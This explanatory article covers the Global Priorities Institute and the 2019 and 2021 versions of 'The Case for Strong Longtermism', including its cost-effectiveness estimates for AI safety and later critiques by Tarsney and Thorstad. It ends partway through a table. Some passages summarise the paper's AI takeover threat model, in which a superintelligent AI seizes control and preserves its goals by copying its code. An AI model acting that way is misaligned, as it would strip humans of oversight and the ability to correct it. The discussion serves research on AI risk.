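# The Global Priorities Institute and the Case for Strong Longtermism in 2019

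## The institute and its 2019 research agenda

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied how people and organisations with limited resources can do the most good. It worked in philosophy and economics and, later, psychology. It opened in January 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. In 2019 GPI's main subject became longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the long-run future go well. That year two Oxford philosophers, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, released "The Case for Strong Longtermism" as a GPI working paper. The paper defends the stronger claim that effects on the very long-run future are the most important feature of our actions today. One of its main examples is work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

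### Origins, staff and money

GPI called its field "global priorities research", which *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) defines as research into how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. Charity evaluators already compared, for example, two ways of preventing blindness. GPI asked more basic questions: how to compare outcomes of very different kinds, how much weight to give people in the far future, and how to choose when evidence is limited.

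The institute grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves and MacAskill (2017) wrote that part of GPI's mission was to "gain widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia". They said that most people in academia had never heard of the movement and that many of those who had were hostile to it. The mission statement in the 2019 agenda is about foundational academic research on how to do good, and does not name the movement. The aim had probably not changed much. A reply to a reader under *Introducing GPI's new research agenda*, the announcement on the movement's online forum, still described part of the mission as bringing topics relevant to effective altruism into the academic mainstream.

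Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker close to the movement. According to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry, it provided a seed grant of £2 million, and two private philanthropists committed another £2 million. By the end of the 2018–19 academic year, funding since the institute's founding totalled £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from other private donors. A further Open Philanthropy grant of $3,298,715 went mainly towards hiring early-career research fellows. Open Philanthropy's Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount. In the institute's last years, Open Philanthropy counted its grants to GPI as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.

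The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was small in 2018–19, its first full academic year, and its report on that year says its post-PhD researchers were all philosophers. Fourteen early-career researchers visited for up to about eight weeks each, and ten more-senior researchers visited for varying periods. GPI began posting working papers on its website in September 2019 and had posted 13 by the time of the report, most of them on longtermism. Economics lagged behind philosophy, which the institute had attributed a year earlier to its founders being philosophers (Global Priorities Institute 2018). Greaves was the first director. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, credits her in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* with the institute's early growth into a community of philosophers and economists.

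### Five basic concepts

GPI's papers lean on a handful of terms that are all older than the institute.

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 lives, while another has a 1% chance of saving 5,000 and otherwise does nothing. The first has an expected value of 10 lives and the second of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. Someone who goes by expected value picks the second, even though it will probably fail. If it does fail, it was still the better choice *ex ante*, that is, judged by the information available when the decision was made.

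*Total utilitarianism* is the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, regardless of who has it or when they live. For example, a world of 10 billion people, each at a well-being level of 8, has a total of 80 billion, while a world of 20 billion people at level 5 has a total of 100 billion. A total utilitarian prefers the second world, although each person there has a worse life. On this view, a future full of happy people is very valuable and losing it would be very bad, even though none of those people exist yet.

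An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Examples would be a pandemic that killed everyone or a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if civilisation recovered.

Longtermists reject *pure time preference*, which means giving well-being less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would count for as much as about 145 deaths five centuries from now (1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145). Longtermists can accept some of economists' other reasons for discounting the future. Greaves and colleagues agree, for instance, that a gain in consumption counts for less if its recipients will be richer than we are.

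### From eighteen topics to one main focus

In the first agenda, from December 2017, Greaves and MacAskill set out 18 topics, including animal welfare, the timing of donations, and whether anyone has a duty to be an effective altruist. "Long-termism", as they then spelled it, came first on the list but was given no special priority. In 2018 it was one of seven topics for GPI's working groups, alongside others such as donor coordination and long-run economic growth.

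Fourteen months after the first agenda, Greaves and colleagues devoted the first part of the new one, eight subsections, to what they called the longtermism paradigm. They named it the main focus of GPI's own research for at least the next two years because the ideas seemed plausible, would overturn a good deal if correct, and had received little academic attention. They moved animal welfare to an appendix of subjects that GPI was not working on. In October 2020, *GPI research agenda version 2.1* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) still put the longtermism paradigm first.

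The paradigm has two components. The first is that, so far as consequences matter to the value of an action, all of them matter, not only the direct or intended ones. The agenda's example is a programme that treats schoolchildren for worms. Its direct effects are on health and schooling, but it may also affect the children's later earnings, untreated children nearby, local politics, population size and economic growth, and these effects count too. This principle conflicts with the view of many medical ethicists that priorities in health care should be set only by the patient's own medical need, and the agenda lists the conflict as an open problem.

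The second component is that a harm or benefit of a given size matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs, which rules out pure time preference.

The radical conclusion also depends on how long the future will be and whether anyone can influence it, which neither component covers. If sentient life could last for a very long time, and if some present actions can predictably change how it goes, then the differences in value between our best options may come mainly from their effects on the far future. According to Greaves and colleagues, economists and policy researchers usually deny the second condition. They think the far future is too intractable to work on directly and recommend economic growth or development instead.

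The definition of long-termism also changed between the two documents. In 2017 it was the view that far-future effects are the primary determinant of the *value* of our actions. By 2019 it was the view that these effects primarily determine the *differences in value* between our actions. The later wording is better suited to choosing between actions, because an enormous future that every available option leaves in place adds the same value to each and gives no reason to prefer any. Both versions are close to what the working paper calls *strong* longtermism, whereas "longtermism" alone now usually has the weaker sense given at the start.

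### The open questions

The agenda is mostly a list of questions, and several of them could sink the programme or send it somewhere unexpected.

One question on the agenda is whether the continued existence of humanity is good in expectation. People often move straight from longtermism to preventing extinction, which assumes that the future will contain more good than bad. Greaves and colleagues treat this as unsettled. They ask how the answer changes under utilitarian and non-utilitarian theories of value, and whether avoiding the worst futures should take priority over securing the best ones. They also raise option value as a partial answer. Extinction is irreversible, so someone unsure whether the future is worth having might still prevent extinction to leave the decision to better-informed descendants. This argument works only if we would be happy to defer to the people who end up deciding.

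Even if the answer is yes, it does not follow that reducing extinction risk comes first. The alternative is a "trajectory change", a smaller but very lasting improvement in how well things go at every later time. Better political institutions might be an example. Raising the value of every future century by a third of a percent could in principle do as much good as slightly reducing the chance of extinction, and which does more good depends on what people can actually bring about. The answer may also depend on population ethics. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people harms nobody, and much of the usual case for preventing extinction no longer applies.

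Economic growth could improve the whole course of the future, but the technology that drives it may also raise the risk of catastrophe. The agenda includes the question of whether growth in consumption, given what drives it now, is even positively correlated with long-term well-being. If it is not, a finance ministry that judges its success by output per person would be using a poor measure.

One unusual item on the agenda is the "long reflection", a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation would work out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. The agenda does not endorse the idea. It lists as open questions whether we are or will be in a situation that warrants such a period, and how anyone could organise it, since later generations can undo the plans of earlier ones.

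Finally, longtermism might be true but make no practical difference, because the projects that look best in the short term, such as cost-effective poverty relief, may also be the best for the long term. Greaves and colleagues mention a worry that this would be a "suspicious convergence", since a project chosen for its results over ten years would have to be rather lucky to also have the best results over ten million.

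The institute's 2019 research agenda also acknowledges technical weak points in the case for longtermism. Its open questions include which effects "wash out" over long periods, whether expected value is the right guide when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit determines the choice, and what to do if we are clueless about the distant results of our acts.

### Where AI appears in the agenda

AI is a minor topic in the 2019 agenda and has no heading of its own. The subsection on catastrophic risk discusses climate change but does not mention AI. The longtermism part lists machine intelligence, brain emulation and atom-by-atom manufacturing as technologies likely to open up high-stakes, morally contentious choices. It mentions artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only once, with nuclear accidents and engineered pandemics, as a danger that growth might increase. Outside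 that part, the appendix on animal welfare includes the question of whether some forms of AI could be sentient. The remaining mentions are in the reading lists, which include Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether slower growth would improve the odds of safe AI, and a talk by Owen Cotton-Barratt on what AI means for building the effective altruism movement.

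The 2017 agenda discussed AI more. In it, Greaves and MacAskill used technical AI safety as their example of a "narrow" way to improve the far future, as opposed to a broad one such as promoting peace. The 2019 agenda used engineered pandemics instead. It also dropped a passage that gave the belief that reducing AI risk might be astronomically important as an example of the "weirder" views that deference to experts would count against. The most likely explanation is that the 2019 agenda was written for academic philosophers and economists, and so left out much of the movement's insider discussion.

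The Global Priorities Institute's output looked quite different by the end. Its closing page lists papers such as "The Shutdown Problem" and "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" under four headings on AI and digital minds. The dated papers under those headings are all from 2022 or later.

### AI risk before the working paper

Effective altruists were already concerned about AI, independently of GPI. In December 2017 Greaves and MacAskill described the movement's usual priorities as global health and development, farm animal welfare, and the reduction of existential risks "with a particular focus on AI". They wrote that long-termism was already very popular in the movement, and that its adherents typically concluded that the most cost-effective option was to reduce existential risks, above all those from new pathogens and AI. They gave no survey figures, but as insiders they were well placed to know.

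In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that studies AI and security policy. The Georgetown grant was more than fifteen times what GPI had received from Open Philanthropy by the end of GPI's first full academic year.

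The working paper of September 2019 therefore cannot be the origin of the movement's concern with AI, or of the first large grants. If anything, the movement influenced the paper. Longtermism was already common among effective altruists but had never been rigorously defended, and in 2017 Greaves and MacAskill had described taking beliefs of that kind and either defending them properly or criticising them as a promising line of research.

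The dates do not show whether the paper later kept people and money in AI safety, or made the cause respectable to academics who would have ignored a blog post. September 2019 is also not a clear starting point for the authors' influence, because MacAskill had given a keynote on a major part of the agenda at a 2018 conference on utilitarianism, and both authors had been arguing with and within the movement for years.

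## The 2019 argument and its estimate for AI safety

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), Greaves and MacAskill build their argument around an imaginary philanthropist called Shivani. She has $10,000 to spend on whatever would most improve the world, and she will consider any kind of project. Greaves and MacAskill argue that she can do much more good by trying to influence the very distant future than by buying malaria nets, which many people regard as the most cost-effective way to improve health in the near term.

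"The Case for Strong Longtermism" mainly defends an axiological thesis, one about which options are better, and treats the deontic question of what people ought to do separately. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim that, in a wide class of decision situations, the option that is best ex ante is one of a fairly small set with the best ex ante effects on the very long-run future. The very long-run future starts 100 or even 1,000 years from now. Shivani could therefore begin by ignoring everything before then, find the few options with the best effects afterwards, and use the nearer effects as little more than tie-breakers.

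### The two premises

The empirical premise is that the expected number of future people is enormous. Suppose civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years, with 10 billion people living in each century. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, so the expected number is:

0.01 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁵ people

The estimate of 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) future people amounts to about 100,000 for each person alive today. Greaves and MacAskill think the figure is conservative, mainly because it leaves out space settlement. If people settled 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems for a billion years, and each system had Earth's present population, 10²⁴ people would live in them. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that scenario would add 10¹⁵ to the expected number of future people.

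The moral premise is that all consequences matter equally, after allowing for how predictable they are. This excludes pure time preference, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that their argument would fail if well-being were discounted at even 1% a year. At that rate, if a constant population with constant well-being lasted for ever, only about 37% of the discounted value would lie more than 100 years away (1.01⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). They put the value beyond 100 years at about a third of the value *within* 100 years, but the ratio is 37 to 63, or nearly three-fifths. Their conclusion still holds, because an infinite future discounted at 1% is worth only about as much as one undiscounted century, so the quadrillion people would count for only as much as about 10 billion.

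Without discounting, a small lasting benefit can easily outweigh a large brief one. A 1% chance of humanity surviving for a billion years gives an expected future of 10 million years, or 100,000 centuries. To match the good that the best short-term action does this century, an action with steady benefits over that whole period needs to do only a hundred-thousandth as much good per century. Greaves and MacAskill add that most governments, firms and donors favour quick results, so the best long-term projects probably still lack funding.

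### Washing out and attractor states

All this assumes that an action's effects last. If ΔS is the average yearly difference in expected value between two actions over the first *t* years, and ΔL is the average yearly difference from then until the future ends at time *T*, the total difference is *t*ΔS + (*T* − *t*)ΔL. The second term covers a vastly longer period, but it can still be smaller than the first if ΔL is tiny. The washing-out hypothesis is that expected effects shrink so fast that this usually happens. Greaves and MacAskill regard it as the most serious objection to their thesis.

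Greaves and MacAskill accept that long-run effects make no difference ex ante to trivial choices, such as whether to click one's fingers. Even a trivial act may change which people are born centuries later, but nobody can foresee whether the change will be for better or worse. Shivani, however, can look for an option whose foreseeable effects last, and one good example is enough to prove the thesis for her. Suppose the best long-run option does at least ten times as much long-run good as any option does in the short run, and that no option does net short-run harm. The best option overall must then have at least nine-tenths of the best long-run benefit, because no short-run benefit is large enough to make up a bigger gap.

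Speeding up progress is a doubtful example. If technology arrives a year early and well-being eventually levels off, the gain is roughly the difference between a year at the final level and a year at today's. That is modest unless the final level is far higher, and there may be no gain at all if progress also brings the end of civilisation forward by a year.

Greaves and MacAskill rely instead on attractor states, conditions of the world that tend to last for an extremely long time once entered. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares them to the holes on a windy putting green, where the ball rolls until it drops into one and stays there. If the world may soon enter one of several attractor states, some are much better than others, and we can change the odds of entering each one, then our influence will not fade quickly.

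Extinction is the clearest case of an attractor. In their 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that $20 billion of asteroid defence would save 8 billion life-years in expectation, at $2.50 each, and suggest that work on AI or synthetic biology would be better value still. A world government is another possible attractor, because it would have no rival states to defeat it and could use surveillance and AI-controlled armies to protect itself from revolts and coups. They also include climate change, though they are unsure whether it qualifies, since people might adapt to a warmer world after a damaging but limited period.

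Greaves and MacAskill discuss advanced AI mainly among the attractor states that do not involve extinction. Humans plausibly dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent species, so AI systems more intelligent than humans would probably gain great control over human affairs. Unlike human rulers, who die, an AI could keep its goals indefinitely, because anyone, including the AI, can copy the code that determines them onto new hardware. Those goals would probably be extremely hard to change once the system was acting in the world. Before then, Shivani can improve the odds of good goals by funding technical or policy work, for which Greaves and MacAskill name OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

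Greaves and MacAskill expected some readers to dismiss this as science fiction, and cited a survey of AI researchers published in 2018. The median estimate for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 100 years, but the mean answer to a closely related question, about AI outperforming humans at all tasks, was 45 years, an inconsistency they noted. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a 2022 survey that gave even odds by 2059, close to the date implied by the 45-year answer. Both surveys predate most of the progress that would now inform a forecast.

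### What $10,000 buys

Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could cut the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, and that smaller sums would cut it proportionally. With 10¹⁵ future lives at stake, that reduction would save 10 billion lives in expectation. Shivani's $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of the $1 billion, so it would save 100,000. The same $10,000 would save about three lives if she spent it on malaria nets, at $3,500 per life.

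Their other worked example is a world government. They give it a 1% chance of arising within a century. They suppose that spending $1 billion would improve the average future life under it by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until the end of civilisation. On these figures, spending $10,000 is worth 100 lives.

AI safety would still save as many lives per dollar as bed nets if $1 billion reduced the risk by only about 3 in 10 billion, some 35,000 times less than assumed. But nearly all of the value comes from future people. If only the 7.7 billion or so people alive in 2019 count, and the catastrophe would kill all of them, $10,000 spent on AI safety saves 0.77 of a life, which is less than the same amount spent on nets would save. A 1% discount rate gives a similar result, about one life.

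In 2019, Greaves and MacAskill give no source or model for the 0.001% and concede that "one could debate these numbers". They say they need only one course of action with a non-minuscule chance of a non-negligible lasting influence. That is not enough, because they had just said, correctly, that everything depends on the numbers and that a low probability of high stakes is not always worth paying for. The better defence is that the break-even point is low.

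Even that defence assumes that the money reduces the risk on balance. OpenAI was trying to build advanced AI as well as make it safe, and a gift that hastened a dangerous system could do expected harm as large as the estimated benefit. In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill answer that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think AI safety work at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. This is plausible for safety research but less clearly so for general support to a developer. By then, they mentioned OpenAI only as a place where safety research is done.

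Greaves and MacAskill also offer two fallbacks for anyone who thinks the evidence for every existing project is too weak. Shivani could fund research into which long-term projects work best, or put her money in a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. To reject the argument on empirical grounds, a critic would then have to be nearly certain that there are no good long-term options now, that there will be none later, and that research would not find any. Funding research helps only if later donors act on the results. Whether waiting is better than spending now depends on further assumptions about returns and risks.

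The same reasoning applies to career choices. Greaves and MacAskill imagine Adam, a graduate choosing between training as a development economist and training as an AI safety researcher. In 2019 they wrote that the considerations that might favour spending Shivani's money on AI safety rather than poverty reduction might similarly favour AI safety for Adam's career. In 2021 they removed the first "might" but kept the second.

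### Does an AI catastrophe cost every future life?

The AI estimate does not fit the role of AI in the argument. Greaves and MacAskill wanted cases other than extinction because not everyone thinks extinction would be astronomically bad. On a person-affecting view, for instance, it may not be. Far more people would agree that if there is going to be a large future population, it matters that its lives go well. Yet the AI estimate multiplies the reduction in risk by all 10¹⁵ future lives, as if the catastrophe left nobody. If people or other beings live on under an AI with bad goals, the loss is only the difference between that future and a better one.

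The world-government calculation includes a factor for how much the future's value would change, a 0.1% improvement in the average life. That factor accounts for the whole thousandfold gap between the 100 lives in that calculation and the 100,000 in the AI calculation. Shivani's donation is worth 10,000 lives if an AI catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the future's value, and 100 if it would destroy a thousandth. Both figures are still higher than the one for bed nets, so the mismatch weakens the AI estimate but doesn't overturn the comparison with nets.

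Multiplying the reduction in risk by the number of future lives is correct if the catastrophe would leave the future worth about nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley define catastrophe this way, so the 0.001% has to be a reduction in the chance of outcomes that bad, and preventing milder ones does not count towards it. They also use a smaller future population of 10¹⁴, which makes £10,000 for AI safety worth 10,000 lives, compared with about four for the best near-term programmes.

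MacAskill has since moved further from treating AI risk as extinction risk. In a comment under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he wrote that AI safety is about "who we want to guide the future", and that there will be a long-term future either way. He estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a more than 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. If he is right, how much would be lost depends largely on how good a future guided by AI would be, which the 2019 estimate does not cover.

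### The 2021 version

Greaves and MacAskill heavily revised *The Case for Strong Longtermism* in 2021. They restricted the thesis to the most important decisions people face today and split it into two claims. The first is that any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and the second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They made a society deciding how to spend its money the main case and discussed Shivani and Adam in a short section on individuals. They also replaced the term "attractor states" with "persistent states", and AI became the only such state they worked through that does not involve extinction.

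Greaves and MacAskill now describe two dangers from AI far more capable than humans. In one, the AI takes over in pursuit of its own aims. In the other, an authoritarian leader uses AI to conquer the world and then hands power to an AI successor with the same ideology.

Greaves and MacAskill also added a derivation of the 0.001% figure. Surveys of experts tended to put the probability of existential catastrophe from such AI at 1–10%. Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1% for the coming century, and define the catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction, which justifies multiplying by all future lives. They then estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of this risk, and 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%. The surveys give some support to the 0.1%, but the 1% is their own judgement, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety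 work.

Greaves and MacAskill replace the estimate of 10¹⁵ future people with three others: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which assumes no chance of space settlement or conscious AI. The table shows the lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 spent. Bed nets now cost about $4,000 per life saved, and the table's figure for nets includes only near-term benefits.

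| Spending | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety outperforms bed nets, by a factor of 4,000. Pandemic prevention comes close, and because Greaves and MacAskill used deliberately cautious figures for it, slightly more generous ones would put it ahead of bed nets. But their thesis requires far-future benefits many times greater than near-term ones, which only AI safety offers on this estimate. The cautious version of the case for strong longtermism therefore depends on the intervention with the least supporting evidence.

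Greaves and MacAskill give numbers on which the AI case would fail. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of catastrophe is 0.001%, and spending $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves an expected 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on bed nets. They call this combination unreasonable, but grant that the issue is contentious. With the same population and their own 0.1% risk estimate, bed nets would do better only if $1 billion removed less than 1/400,000 of the risk.

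The restricted estimate also weakens the claim that AI risk is unlike extinction risk. The paper's argument for a large population after an AI takeover rests partly on the possibility that AIs themselves might be conscious and spread through space. Someone who gives no chance to conscious AI or to space settlement cannot use that argument. For them, a takeover that eliminated humanity would be an extinction, and of the two dangers, mainly the authoritarian one would still leave a large population whose lives could go better or worse.

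### Preventing catastrophe without longtermism

The paper later became the first chapter after the introduction in *Essays on Longtermism*, which Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited for Oxford University Press. In the same book, Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at GPI, argue that governments do not need longtermism to justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes. GPI released their argument as a working paper, *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024).

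Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk of one at 17% or more over a century. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade.

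Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years, which they judge would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. About 80% of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's cost. MacAskill made a similar argument in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), where he put America's willingness to pay to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe killing everyone in the country at over $1 trillion.

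The assumed reduction of 0.1 points is also a judgement. Per $1 billion, it is a quarter of the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill suppose for AI, so the two arguments depend on broadly similar optimism about what money can achieve. Most of the package goes to protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance.

The main difference is the standard the spending has to meet. On the 2019 figures, AI safety work costs about $13,000 per present life saved, compared with $3,500 for bed nets. Counting only American lives, it costs about $300,000 per life saved, less than a twentieth of the lowest official value of a life. A government that already pays millions of dollars to save a citizen's life should therefore fund it, but for someone in Shivani's position, who can buy nets, AI safety work is the better choice only if the benefits to future generations are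 counted too.

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument goes too far as a basis for government policy. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, then a tiny reduction in existential risk could justify extreme sacrifices now, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, but they could accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which Shulman and Thornley argue would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They think longtermists should campaign for governments to use it, and separately try to persuade the public to pay for things that do little for people now alive, such as refuges to help civilisation recover.

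## Models of lasting effects and of when to spend

The 2019 estimate for AI safety multiplies a reduction in risk by the whole expected future population. This is right only if nothing later undoes the benefit. Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, two philosophers who worked at GPI, have modelled what happens when later events can undo it. Their results differ enormously, mostly because of different assumptions about risk in the distant future. A separate dispute is about when to spend, since a donor who accepts the whole argument might still do better to invest the money for later generations to spend.

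### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper that the journal *Synthese* published in 2023, Tarsney asks whether the future's importance grows faster than our ability to influence it declines. He imagines a foundation with $1 million to spend. It could fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would produce 10,000 years of healthy life (about 333 lives saved, at 30 years each). It could instead fund work against existential risk, such as research on new pathogens. This would make it slightly more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now, when Tarsney starts counting the benefits.

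After that, two kinds of event can cancel the difference. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere, so there would have been a civilisation anyway. Tarsney gives these events a combined yearly rate, *r*. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate, although it has nothing to do with caring less about later people. The expected value of the risk-reduction work is:

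EV = *p* × ∫₀ᵀ [*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ · *n*(*s*(*t* − *t*₀))] e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *p* is the increase in the probability that civilisation exists at the start, *v*ₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, and *v*ₛ is the value produced each year around each settled star. Settlement begins at time *t*₀ and spreads at speed *s*, and the period ends at time *T*. The number of stars within the distance covered so far is *n*, which grows roughly with the cube of time. If people never leave the solar system, the *v*ₛ term disappears, and the value of a long future is roughly *pv*ₑ/*r*.

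Tarsney mostly chose values unfavourable to longtermism:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| *p*, for $1 million | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| *v*ₑ | 6 billion healthy life-years a year |
| *v*ₛ | 300 million healthy life-years a year per star |
| *s* | one-tenth of the speed of light |
| *t*₀ | 0 (settlement starts 1,000 years from now) |
| *T* | 10¹⁴ years, or 500 million if people stay in the solar system |

To get *p*, he supposes that if all of humanity worked only on its survival for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. He then works out what share of that labour $1 million would buy.

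With space settlement, the risk-reduction work beats the health programmes if *r* is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Tarsney thinks the true rate could well be that low, though this is far from obvious. Without settlement, *r* must be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one cancelling event every 83 million years. He calls this extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed it.

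The first threshold depends little on the alternative use of the money. Tarsney (2020), an earlier version, used cash transfers worth 3,000 healthy life-years as the alternative and found a threshold of 0.000182. More than tripling the alternative's value lowered the threshold by only about a quarter, because in this range a tenfold drop in *r* makes the longtermist option about 10,000 times more valuable.

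The value of *p* matters much more for AI. On the 2019 estimate, $1 million reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's *p*. Neither paper makes the comparison, but putting the AI figure into the version of Tarsney's model without space settlement, and counting benefits from now on, raises the threshold to about 0.6% a year, or a 45% chance of a cancelling event each century. The case for preferring AI safety to health programmes therefore doesn't depend on space settlement if one accepts the 2019 guess about AI, though it almost certainly does if one prefers Tarsney's very low *p*.

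AI also requires a different target, because an AI that replaced humanity might count as an intelligent civilisation, and Tarsney's example would then show no loss. The target would have to be something like a civilisation guided by good values, and *r* would include the chance that good values decay or that someone later corrects bad ones. Tarsney expects *r* to be higher for reforms of values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform or achieve it without our help. AI safety avoids this problem if an AI would keep its goals indefinitely, as Greaves and MacAskill argue.

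All these thresholds are calculated as if *r* were known. Tarsney thinks we should average over its possible values instead, which changes the result greatly. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of space settlement and, given settlement, a 1-in-1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million a year or lower. With settlement and a rate of one in a million, the longtermist option is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes. The chance of being in that situation is one in a million, so the option is still worth 47 times as much in expectation. Adding small chances of faster travel, and of stars powering huge numbers of happy simulated minds, raises the figure to 160 billion. A referee suggested that the probability of such scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney thinks is overconfident.

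So the expected-value case still holds, but on some plausible views nearly all of the expected value comes from a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may depend either on debatable empirical claims or on a willingness to base decisions on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On more optimistic assumptions, including a *p* of 10⁻⁷, he thinks the relevant probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more. The 2019 AI estimate is much closer to this optimistic case.

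### The same risk in every century

Many longtermists believe that existential risk is high. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) objects that high risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. His argument extends a model by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, and Thomas Adamczewski.

Suppose every century humanity survives has value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. If we survive this century, we get *v* for it, an expected (1 − *r*)*v* for the next, (1 − *r*)²*v* for the one after, and so on. The sum is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by an absolute amount *d* raises our chance of getting that sum by *d*, so the gain is *dv*/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, *v*/*r* is only five centuries' worth of value, so preventing a catastrophe now does limited good because another is likely to follow soon.

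The following calculation applies this formula to the 2019 AI estimate, which neither Thorstad nor Greaves and MacAskill do. Shivani's $10,000 reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and each century contains 10 billion lives, so *dv* is one life. Dividing by *r* gives 100 lives if the risk is 1% a century and 5 if it is 20%, compared with about three for bed nets. The risk would have to be 1 in 100,000 a century for the result to return to 100,000 lives.

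In *High risk, low reward*, a later paper on the same problem, Thorstad shows that removing a *fraction* *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv* however high the risk is. So even if a large risk is easier to reduce than a small one, as a pessimist might answer, that helps less than one might expect. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. That would be worth 1% of a century, or 1,000 lives per $10,000, if AI were the only risk, and less if there were others.

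Thorstad also considers models in which the value of each century grows over time. If value grows with the square of time, removing 10% of this century's risk is worth nearly 50,000 times the present century when the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%. Growth therefore restores the astronomical figures mainly for people who think the risk is low. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues more generally that leading models leave out important parameters, which makes their estimates of the value of reducing risk many orders of magnitude too high.

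The formula *dv*/*r* is essentially Tarsney's result without space settlement, and it is just as sensitive to uncertainty about *r*. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 1% chance that it is low enough for civilisation to last 10 million centuries. The average gain from $10,000 is then about 100,000 lives again, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. Thorstad's model is a reason to reject the 2019 estimate only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will stay high.

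### A dangerous period that ends

The usual reply to Thorstad is that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk is high now because our technology has advanced faster than our wisdom, but it will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. Surviving this century would then give us a good chance of a very long future. The table applies Thorstad's formulas to the 2019 AI figures, a calculation that, again, neither side makes.

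| Risk of extinction per century | Lives saved by $10,000 |
|---|---:|
| 20% for ever | 5 |
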